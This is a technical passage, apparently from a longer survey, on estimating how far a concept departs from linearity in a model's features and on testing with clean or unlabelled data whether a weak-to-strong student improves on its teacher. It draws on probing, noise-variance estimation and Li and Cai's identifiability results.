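2. The second measures how far each input's average label lies from the linear fit, with a correction for the number of fitted weights. It is too high if the model lacks a term.

If the linear model is right and the noise is Gaussian with the same variance on every input, the ratio of the second estimate to the first follows an F distribution.

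Suppose the 5,000 labels cover 2,500 inputs, with two labels each. If the residual varies across inputs like Gaussian noise, the second estimate averages σ² + 2ε. With a noise variance of 0.09 and ε = 0.01, the ratio of the second estimate to the first is about 1.22, while chance variation around 1 is about 0.05. Half the difference between the two estimates gives ε to within about 0.0024. The test would probably miss an ε of 0.001, because the expected ratio would be 1.02.

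The main assumption is that repeated labels have independent errors. If every annotator misreads sarcasm in the same way, the shared mistake looks like part of the target, and the probe's failure to reproduce it looks like a residual. Asking the same annotator twice has a similar problem, because people remember their answers.

### Comparing similar inputs

When inputs do not repeat, nearby inputs might work instead. The simplest estimate, which appears in *Adaptive Inference in Multivariate Nonparametric Regression Models Under Monotonicity* (2020), is half the mean squared difference between each input's label and its nearest neighbour's label. It assumes that the target changes little between neighbours.

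Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (2018), in *A nearest neighbor estimate of the residual variance*, split the data in half, multiply each label in one half by the label of its nearest neighbour in the other half, and average the products. This average estimates the mean square of the part of the labels that the features can predict by any formula. Subtracting it from the mean square of the labels gives an estimate of the noise variance. For bounded labels, the random variation in this estimate is of order n^(−½) however many features there are.

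For a smooth target and well-spread inputs, the upper bound on its systematic error is of order n^(−2/d), which can exceed the random variation once d is above 4. With 1,000 features, halving n^(−2/d) takes 2^500 times as many examples. Devroye and colleagues say that this dependence on dimension is inevitable without stronger assumptions.

In a high-dimensional space, an input's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than a random input. For 5,000 inputs with 1,000 independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the squared distance to the nearest input is still about 86% of the squared distance to a random one. If a target of variance 1 is nearly linear in those features, the simple nearest-neighbour estimate gives a noise variance of about 0.95 when the correct value is 0.09. Subtracting the probe's predictions first would still leave an estimate close to the sum of noise and residual, because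 neighbours' residuals would also be nearly unrelated. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which helps somewhat.

When these methods look for neighbours in the student's feature space, they also count information missing from those features as noise. Both this and the simple estimate's systematic error inflate the noise estimate, which makes ε look smaller than it is.

### Predicting the probe's errors

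A residual that depends on the features leaves a pattern in the probe's errors. To test for such a pattern, Shah and Bühlmann (2015), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, fit the linear model, then train a flexible method such as a random forest to predict its errors from the features. They repeat the procedure on simulated Gaussian noise to see how much apparent pattern arises by chance. If the real errors are more predictable than nearly all of the simulated ones, the linear model has probably missed a real pattern.

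The choice of flexible method affects what the test can detect. In one example, with 10 measurements on each of 442 diabetes patients, a standard test for squares and products of the measurements gives a p-value of about 10%. A method that looks for a few important terms among them gives a p-value below 1%. The choice matters more for a probe, since 1,000 features have 499,500 pairwise products. An ordinary test that includes all these products would need more than half a million examples.

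If there are at least as many independent features as examples, a linear head can usually fit every label exactly, leaving no errors to examine. Shah and Bühlmann handle this case by assuming that only a few features matter, which may be unrealistic for a concept spread over many activations. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (Janková, Shah and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to logistic regression, the usual method for classification probes.

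These tests can show that a residual exists, but finding no pattern does not show that ε is small. They cannot detect residuals like the one in the Gaussian model.

A nonlinear model with a lower error gives a numerical lower limit. No model can have an average squared error below σ² on fresh noisy labels. Subtracting another model's error from that of the best linear head therefore removes at least all the noise:

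ε ≥ (best linear head's error) − (other model's error).

The comparison must use the best head's error, which is 0.10 in the earlier example, not the fitted probe's, which is 0.125. A neural network with an error of 0.115 beats the probe by 0.01, but this proves nothing about ε, because the probe's estimation error of 0.025 could account for the whole gap. A network with an error of 0.095 would show that ε is at least 0.005.

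The other model does not have to use the student's features. A model that reads the original text can reveal information missing from those features, whereas a nonlinear probe on the same activations can reveal only nonlinearity. If the residual is made of products, a natural candidate is the probe from *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), which adds terms for products of two or more activations to a linear probe. Its second-order terms could capture the whole residual on the toy target 2x₁ + x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

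### With fewer examples than features

Fitting a probe normally takes more examples than features. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, show how to estimate the best probe's error from far fewer examples, without finding that probe.

To see how this is possible, suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels also have mean 0.

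1. Multiply an example's feature vector x by its label y. The average of yx over all examples is the weight vector w of the best head.
2. Take two different examples, with labels y and y′ and feature vectors x and x′. Because the examples are independent, the average of yy′(x · x′) is w · w, the squared length of w.
3. With these features, the squared length of w is exactly the variance that the best head explains. Averaging over all pairs in the sample estimates it, and subtracting it from the variance of the labels gives the unexplained part.

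Each pair is very noisy, but n examples form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For labels with variance 1, the error of the estimate is at most of order √(d + n)/n, so a constant multiple of √d examples is enough for a rough answer. Kong and Valiant's Theorem 4 assumes only that the distribution has no extreme tails, so the labels need not follow a linear model.

The unexplained part is again σ² + ε. The estimate also has a standard error of about 0.11 with 1,000 Gaussian features, 500 examples and a head that explains 90% of the variance. That is small enough to distinguish a mostly linear concept from one with no linear component, but too large to detect an ε of 0.01.

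The method is more attractive when there are very many features, as when fine-tuning is approximated as fitting a head to the derivatives with respect to every parameter. With a million features, √(d + n)/n falls to 0.1 at about 10,000 examples, while an ordinary fit would need more than a million.

The method requires knowing the correlations between features. These can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, but doing so generally takes at least on the order of d inputs. If the correlations are unknown, the number of labels needed rises to nearly d. Without any limit on the correlations or the weights, some constant multiple of d labels is not enough to distinguish a perfectly linear concept from pure noise, because the concept may depend on directions in which the features hardly vary.

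Kong and Valiant also estimate the error rate of the best linear classifier. That estimate assumes Gaussian features and labels that follow a logistic model, so it assumes that the residual we want to measure doesn't exist.

### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

For noise-free labels of ±1, the best head's error rate is at most ε. But a low error rate does not imply a small ε, since in the earlier example a head classified the sign of x perfectly even though ε was 0.25.

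In the earlier construction, the linear rule is the concept, and 1% of inputs lie a hundred times farther from zero than the rest. The residual there was 0.96, close to the target's whole variance of 1. The rare inputs make the least-squares weight so small that the output is nearly zero on almost every input, although its sign is always right.

Accuracy can therefore show that ε is large but not that it is small. If no linear classifier can exceed 90% accuracy, ε is at least 0.10, but if one reaches 100%, ε could be anything from zero to almost 1. Label errors complicate the comparison further, because even a perfect classifier scores only about 95% when 5% of the test labels are randomly wrong.

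AUROC, another common measure, is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it has the same weakness. The probe in the example with ε = 0.96 has a perfect AUROC.

Weak-to-strong research also uses accuracy this way. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) measures linear separability by training a linear classifier on the activations from each layer and pretraining checkpoint, then testing it on a held-out fifth of the data. The resulting accuracy can track how well a linear boundary separates the classes, but it does not estimate the ε in the squared-error theorems. Fitting a least-squares head to the same activations and labels would give a held-out squared error, which puts an upper limit on ε.

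### Probes and fine-tuning

Burns and colleagues compared linear probes with fine-tuning on a subset of their language tasks. The probes were logistic regressions on the strong model's final activations. Average test accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tune on the teacher's labels, then fit a probe with correct labels | 78% |
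| Fine-tune on correct labels | 82% |

They conclude from the difference between 72% and 82% that the final activations do not represent most of these tasks completely linearly. Under some assumptions, the difference also gives a lower bound on ε. The tasks have yes-or-no answers, which we can code as ±1.

1. The fine-tuned model disagrees with 18% of the labels. If label errors are random, at most 18% of the labels are wrong, because no model can predict random errors.
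2. A linear classifier that disagrees with 28% of the labels must then disagree with the target on at least 10% of inputs.
3. Each of these disagreements costs a squared error of at least 1. If no linear head does better than the probe, ε is therefore at least 0.10, or a tenth of the target's variance when both answers are equally common.

The condition in step 3 is the weak point, because large models have thousands of activations and a probe trained on limited data may fall well short of the best head. If the best head's accuracy were 80%, the lower limit would be only 0.02. These accuracies don't give an upper limit.

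Fine-tuning on the teacher's labels raised the probe's accuracy to 78%, which closed 60% of the gap. Burns and colleagues infer that the correct answers became more linearly represented, even though the labels contained the teacher's mistakes. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.04 instead of 0.10. The drop is consistent with a smaller residual but does not prove it, since accuracy can rise without a fall in ε.

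They suggest using this effect by first fine-tuning on the teacher's labels to make the concept more linear, then applying a simpler method based on linear probes. In their experiment, they trained the probe on correct labels. A probe trained on the teacher's labels might reproduce more of the teacher's mistakes, because the fine-tuned features may represent those mistakes better too.

### When the probe learns the task

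A probe can also learn a concept from its own training labels, making the model appear to represent that concept. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with meaningless labels. In its control for part-of-speech tagging, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on words seen in training only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

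They probed ELMo, an early language model, with linear probes and with small neural networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs).

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is hardly better on real tags but much better at memorizing. Cutting it to 10 hidden units reduced memorization while barely lowering its accuracy on real tags. Dropout, a popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably help.

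*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this test, arguing that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, so the task hardly resembles natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that could transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure reflects how hard the labels are to learn, and the paper argues that it does not require careful tuning of the probe.

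Memorization matters less for estimating ε than for interpreting a model. If a linear head has low squared error on fresh inputs, ε is small on inputs of that kind, regardless of how the head got its weights. But Hewitt and Liang's result is a reason for caution about new kinds of input, because a probe that recognizes individual words can do well on a test set containing the same words and then fail on unfamiliar ones.

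Even an MLP that learned the task from scratch gives a valid lower bound on ε if it predicts held-out labels better than the best linear head. Subtracting control scores can hide this result. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) defines a "linear separability gap" as the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's. With Hewitt and Liang's figures for the large MLP, this gap is −21.5 points, even though the MLP was slightly more accurate on the real task. The gap therefore does not measure the residual.

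A control must also account for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help when transplanted into a direct answer. Activations from early positions help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

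Heavy tuning can also make a probe look more accurate than it is, because researchers often fit a probe to every layer and report the best result. In the example with 5,000 test examples, a held-out error of 0.125 has a standard error of about 0.0025. If 32 layers were equally good and their test errors varied independently, the lowest error would be about 0.005 too low, half the size of an ε of 0.01. Testing the chosen layer on fresh data removes this bias. For the weak-to-strong guarantees, that layer must also be the one the student's head uses.

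### Linear and nonlinear probes in current models

Several papers from 2026 compare linear probes with MLPs on the same activations:

- *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probes for misconceptions on two datasets, Eedi and ConceptKT, in 12 combinations of model and condition each.
- *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probes four models for the truthfulness of medical answers.
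- *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) probes three models for hallucinations in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two.
- *MedProb* (2026) probes vision-language models on questions about medical images.

| Concept | Measure | MLP minus linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, Eedi | Macro-F1 | −0.024 to +0.012 |
| Misconceptions, ConceptKT | Macro-F1 | +0.007 to +0.032 |
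| Truthfulness of medical answers | AUROC | +0.023 on average |
| Hallucinations | AUROC | −0.194 to +0.030 |
| Medical images, two models | Accuracy | −0.4 and +0.2 percentage points |

Macro-F1 is a score similar to accuracy that gives every class equal weight. Most of the differences are small, and the papers generally conclude that the information is largely linear. That conclusion is reasonable for these measures, but none of the comparisons includes the squared errors and noise estimates needed to calculate ε.

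The negative differences also show how much training affects the comparison. A large enough MLP can imitate a linear probe very closely, so with unlimited data and successful training it should do at least as well. Yet for Mistral on Hinglish, the AUROC was 0.893 with the linear probe and only 0.699 with the MLP. If limited data or poor training can lower an MLP's AUROC that much, a difference near zero is weak evidence that the activations contain no further nonlinear information.

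More data may reveal small nonlinear effects. The MLP was worse in 11 of 12 comparisons on Eedi but better in all 12 on ConceptKT, with 15,384 examples. The concepts and datasets differ in other ways, so dataset size is only one possible explanation.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. For one model in *MedProb*, Qwen3-VL-8B, the MLP raised average accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% but lowered macro-F1 from 82.3% to 71.3%.

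Nonlinear decoding made a clearer difference in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which tested 72 combinations of model and task. The model's own output layer could decode the answer from the activations in 61 of them, and a trained variant of that method added one more. An MLP succeeded in five of the remaining ten. These five cases do not establish a residual, because neither simpler method is a linear probe trained on the task, and such a probe might also have succeeded. A control-task check ruled out six other apparent successes because the probe also did well on the control labels.

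When an MLP does no better than a linear probe, the information may also be missing from the features. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examined whether CLIP, a model that relates images to text, retains spatial relations such as one object being left of another. At the last layer, switching from a linear probe to an MLP raised the paper's score for spatial information only from 0.066 to 0.086. A linear probe given just the list of words in each caption scored 0.359. The paper concludes that the final text representation had lost the relation rather than encoded it nonlinearly. For a student with those features, the residual would be large even though the two probes score nearly the same.

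## What can be known without clean labels, and how many are needed?

Without clean labels, a probe can only learn from the teacher's labels, which repeats the student's own training. Its error on new inputs therefore estimates the misfit M, not the residual ε, and M can be smaller or larger than ε. If the target is 2x₁ + x₂ + ½x₁x₂ and the teacher outputs x₁ + x₂, the probe fits the labels perfectly although ε is ¼. If the target is 2x₁ + x₂ and the teacher outputs x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the probe has an error of 1 although ε is zero.

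Li and Cai prove that no other use of unlabelled inputs can answer the question in general. They also show that, for a given teacher and student, the missing information is a single number that can be estimated from clean labels without measuring ε.

### Two targets with identical unlabelled data

Their example uses three independent random signs, u, z and v. The student's features are u and z, and two teachers output

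g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v.

The target is either ½u + v or −½u − v. A linear head drops v, so the students learn 2u + z and −2u + z whichever target is true. The misfit is 1 for both teachers, and ε is 1 for both targets. The errors for the first teacher are as follows.

| Target | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

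Dropping the v in the first teacher's labels hurts the student under the first target, where v is correct, and helps under the second, where v has the wrong sign. For the second teacher, the results are swapped.

Everything one can compute without clean labels is the same in both cases, including the output of any further student trained on any mixture of the two teachers. Any procedure that guesses the sign of the gain without clean labels therefore behaves identically under both targets and is wrong at least half the time for at least one of them, even if ε is known to be 1.

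The ambiguity arises because we can add any function to the target and subtract it from every teacher's error without changing any labels. Disagreements between teachers show how their errors differ, but not what error they share.

The identification theorem of Li and Cai describes exactly what is missing. For any linear training method that does not change with the labels,

G = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, g − s⟩.

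Unlabelled inputs are enough to compute the first two terms. The third requires the average product of the target and the difference between teacher and student. In the example this difference is v, and the average product is 1 for one target and −1 for the other. With several teachers, the data determine all the gains only if they determine the target's projection onto the span of these differences.

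Choosing between two students requires a different average, ⟨f, s₁ − s₂⟩. For unrestricted linear heads, s₁ − s₂ lies inside the student's span and g − s lies outside it, so knowing one average gives no information about the other. If the target were ½u or −½u, both realizable, the first teacher's gain would be 1 either way, but its student's error would be 3.25 for one target and 7.25 for the other. So even exact linearity, which guarantees a gain, does not determine which teacher to use.

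### Knowledge that narrows the range

An upper limit on ε from an outside source confines the gain to the interval M ± 2√(εM), from the earlier section on nearly linear concepts. In the example, this interval is 1 ± 2, and the gains for the two targets are at its ends. The upper end is never negative, so a limit on ε can sometimes prove a gain but never a loss.

An approximate guess f₀ at the target can make the interval narrower. If the part of f − f₀ outside the span has a root mean square of at most ρ, the gain of an unrestricted head lies within

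M − 2⟨f₀, g − s⟩ ± 2ρ√M,

and again no narrower interval is possible without further information. In the earlier example with a residual of 0.1x₁x₂ and teacher's labels that contain 0.1x₁x₂ + 0.2x₁x₃ outside the span, a limit on ε alone gave a range of about 0.005 to 0.095. A guess of 0.08x₁x₂, with ρ = 0.02, narrows this to about 0.025 to 0.043, around the true gain of 0.03. However, the value of ρ is still an assumption that unlabelled data cannot check.

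Knowing how the teachers were trained can also help. If a teacher is the exact least-squares fit to the target on known features, its labels reveal the part of the target that lies in the span of those features. The part that no teacher's features can express remains hidden. Li and Cai prove that the data then determine every gain if and only if no student's output has a component in this hidden space.

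If this condition holds with a single least-squares teacher, the student cannot improve on the teacher. The student's function is then a weighted sum of the teacher's features, and the teacher is already the best such sum.

When the students' outputs do extend into the hidden space, the sign of the gain can remain unknown even if every teacher is trained perfectly. In another of the paper's examples, one teacher has the feature u and the other has v, and the target is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. The teachers output u and v in both cases, each with an error of 5. The student's only feature is u − v + 2z. When it learns from the first teacher, its gain is 0.17 if the target is u + v + 2z and −2.5 if the target is u + v − 2z. The teachers' errors, the mean square of the target and ε are the same in both cases, so knowing them would not show whether the gain is positive or negative.

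Such exact training rules seem unlikely to hold for language models. They also leave out noise in the teacher's training labels, which is the main source of the gain in some other weak-to-strong theories. Li and Cai allow for small deviations from the rules, but the rules cannot be verified with unlabelled data.

### Testing the gain directly

Clean labels supply the missing average ⟨f, g − s⟩. If y is a clean label whose noise averages to zero on every input, the average of y(g − s) over a random sample estimates it without bias. This is the same as comparing the two models on clean examples, because

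(g − y)² − (s − y)² = g² − s² − 2y(g − s).

The square of the label cancels, and the noise cancels on average, so the mean of the left-hand side over all inputs is exactly G. One can test whether the student has improved on its teacher by measuring both models' squared errors on the same clean examples and subtracting.

This comparison is valid for any teacher and student fixed before anyone looked at the clean labels. The student doesn't have to be linear, and all of its parameters can be fine-tuned. A similar argument works for cross-entropy, which is also linear in the label. For accuracy on yes-or-no questions, random label errors at rate q multiply the measured gain by 1 − 2q, so the measured gain shrinks but keeps its sign if q is below one half.

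### The number of labels

Suppose the misfit is 0.05, the true gain is 0.03, and the labels have mean zero and variance 1. With many unlabelled inputs, the estimate of ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² is almost exact, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the average of 2y(g − s).

1. The mean square of g − s is the misfit. If the size of the label is unrelated to the size of the disagreement, the variance of 2y(g − s) is about 4 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.2.
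2. With n labels, the standard error is √(0.2/n).
3. For the gain to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.015, so n is 0.2/0.015², or about 900.

Subtracting the squared errors directly usually takes fewer labels. The difference also equals −2(y − m)(g − s), where m is the midpoint between the teacher's and the student's outputs, so only the part of the label that the midpoint fails to predict now adds to the variance. With a teacher's error of 0.10 and a student's error of 0.07, the midpoint has an error of 0.0725. By the same approximation, the difference then reaches two standard errors with about 60 labels if they are noise-free, and about 140 if their noise variance is 0.09.

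In general, if V is the mean square of the part of the label left unpredicted, a gain of k standard errors takes about

n = 4k²VM/G²

labels. Halving the gain while keeping the misfit the same quadruples the number. The number of features does not appear in the formula, whereas fitting a probe normally takes more examples than features.

Estimating the sign correctly takes fewer labels than proving it. In the first calculation, an estimate from 900 labels has the correct sign about 98% of the time but exceeds two standard errors only about half the time. Exceeding two standard errors 98% of the time takes about 3,600 labels. Li and Cai's general bounds also require four times as many labels to prove a sign as to guess it correctly.

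They also show that the number of labels needed for one sign grows like the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of error. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles the number. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Testing several teachers at once may or may not require more clean labels. Li and Cai simulated gains of size 0.25 and counted how many random clean labels were needed to get the sign of every gain right 90% of the time.

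| What the students drop | 2 teachers | 256 teachers |
|---|---|---|
| The same function for every teacher | about 100–110 | about 100–110 |
| Unrelated functions | 175 | 749 |

In the first row, one average determines every sign. The formula above gives 105 labels when the misfit and V are both 1, which agrees with the simulation here. In the second row, each teacher needs its own average, but all the averages use the same labels, so 128 times as many teachers require only about four times as many labels.

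Using the same labels to choose the most promising teacher and to test it requires a correction. If the true gains of 32 teachers are all zero and their estimates are independent, the largest estimate will on average be about two standard errors above zero. In simulations, Li and Cai found that an ordinary confidence interval for the chosen teacher was too optimistic. A bound covering all 32 teachers remained valid, as did testing the chosen teacher on a separate sample.

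Someone with a few hundred clean labels could also train the student on them directly. But an unrestricted head with 1,000 Gaussian features, a noise variance of 0.09 and ε = 0.01 would need about 2,700 clean labels to get below the error of 0.07 that the student reached with its teacher's labels. So a set of clean labels that is large enough for a test may be far too small for training. The teacher's labels can lose their advantage over direct training when the target depends mostly on a few directions. One simulation with such a target and 50 features used clean labels to choose a mixture of about eight teachers. Well-tuned ridge regression on the same number of clean labels alone did better than this method once there were more than a few dozen labels, or a few hundred if the method also used exact knowledge of the teachers' training rules.

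### What the clean sample can miss

A random sample may contain no examples of a rare kind of input. Suppose the student's advantage on ordinary inputs is 0.03, but on 0.1% of inputs the teacher is right and the student is off by 10. Those inputs add 0.1 to the student's mean squared error, so the true gain is about −0.07. A sample of 900 inputs has a 41% chance of containing none of them. The estimated gain would then be about 0.03, and its standard error would not reflect the missing inputs.

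Li and Cai show that the number of random labels needed does not depend only on the average quantities in the theory. They construct problems that have the same misfits and the same correlations between models but need very different numbers of labels, because the important inputs are common in one problem and rare in another.

In this example, unlabelled data would reveal the danger. The gain depends only on inputs where teacher and student disagree, which can be found by running both models. Labelling only those inputs can also reduce the number of labels needed. If the two models differ by 1 on 5% of inputs and agree on the rest, the misfit is 0.05, and the earlier 900 labels fall to about 45. Li and Cai's results cover only labels on randomly chosen inputs and leave deliberate choice as an open problem. Labelling only the inputs where the models disagree also can't reveal mistakes they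 share, which don't affect the gain but do affect whether the student is good enough to use.

Systematic errors in the supposedly clean labels are harder to deal with. If the labels average f + b instead of f, the estimated gain is off by −2⟨b, g − s⟩, however many labels there are. With a misfit of 0.05 and a bias b with mean square 0.01, this error can be as large as 0.045, more than the gain of 0.03. Labels that share the teacher's mistakes bias the estimate in the teacher's favour. In the extreme case where the "clean" labels are the teacher's own, the teacher appears perfect and the estimated gain is −M.

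Li and Cai's experiments all use synthetic data, and their theory covers squared error and one linear training method with fixed settings. If someone retunes the ridge penalty for each teacher, the theorems about several teachers no longer apply. The direct comparison on clean examples has fewer restrictions, but it measures the gain only on the kind of inputs sampled.

### When nobody can supply clean labels

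Sometimes supervisors cannot determine the right answer now but will learn it later, as with a forecast, and the direct test can be run then. It is harder to test a concept that supervisors cannot judge however much effort they put in, which is the case weak-to-strong research is meant to address.

One way to estimate classifiers' accuracies without labels is to use how often they agree. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) does this for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the true answers are equally often yes and no, we code them as ±1, and the classifiers make their mistakes independently. If a classifier has accuracy p both when the true answer is yes and when it is no, its correlation with the truth is a = 2p − 1, and the average product of two classifiers' answers is a₁a₂. For three classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 80%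 and 70%, the average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. These alone give a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. If the classifiers do better than chance, a₁ = 0.8, so the first classifier's accuracy is 90%.

This method fails when classifiers share mistakes. If three classifiers always make the same errors, they agree perfectly, and the formula rates each as 100% accurate. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) allows groups of classifiers to be dependent, but notes that its model's parameters are then not unique in general, though this does not affect its algorithms. A student trained on its teacher's labels is obviously dependent on the teacher.

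Logical relations between concepts can expose some shared errors. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement between classifiers with constraints, such as that an input cannot belong to two mutually exclusive classes. If the classifiers' answers violate a constraint, at least one answer must be wrong. On four real datasets, the estimated accuracies came within a few percentage points of the true ones. But the method cannot detect a shared mistake that violates no constraint.

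Independence is less useful for squared error. Li and Cai consider at least three teachers, each of whose labels is a multiple of the target plus an error unrelated to the other teachers' students. Unlabelled data then determine how the students compare, except for one unknown number, because doubling the target and halving every multiple leaves the labels unchanged. One average computed from clean labels would supply that number, but the gains would remain unknown. Yes-or-no answers avoid this particular problem because the target is always ±1.

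However, an inaccurate judge can still reveal the sign of the gain if its mistakes are unrelated to the difference between teacher and student. For example, if a judge of yes-or-no questions picks the correct answer 70% of the time where the two models disagree, whichever model is right, the measured gain is 0.4 times the true one. The sign is correct, but the test needs about six times as many labels as it would with clean ones. If the judge tends to share the teacher's misconceptions, the comparison is biased towards the teacher, and measuring that bias requires clean labels.

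A limit on ε could instead come from outside evidence, most naturally from concepts that people can label. With M = 0.05, a guaranteed gain requires ε below 0.0125. For a target with variance 1, this means assuming that a linear head explains more than 98.75% of the variance in a concept that nobody can label. If researchers measured ε for 99 concepts that people can label, and the new concept were effectively another random draw from the same population, the chance that its ε exceeds all 99 would be at most 1%. But a concept that is beyond the supervisors is not a random draw, and it may be more complicated than the others or represented differently in the model. Results on easier examples of the same concept have a similar weakness, since the residual can grow when the inputs change.

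It may be easier to defend a different assumption, that labels from supervisors who don't understand a concept contain almost none of its residual. The gain is then close to the misfit even when ε is large, as with the uninformed teacher earlier. The assumption is plausible for parts of the concept that the supervisors miss completely, but less plausible for parts that they understand even though the student's features can't express them. Even where it holds, it supports only the claim that the student is better than its teacher, because the student's error still includes the whole of ε, which could be most of the concept.
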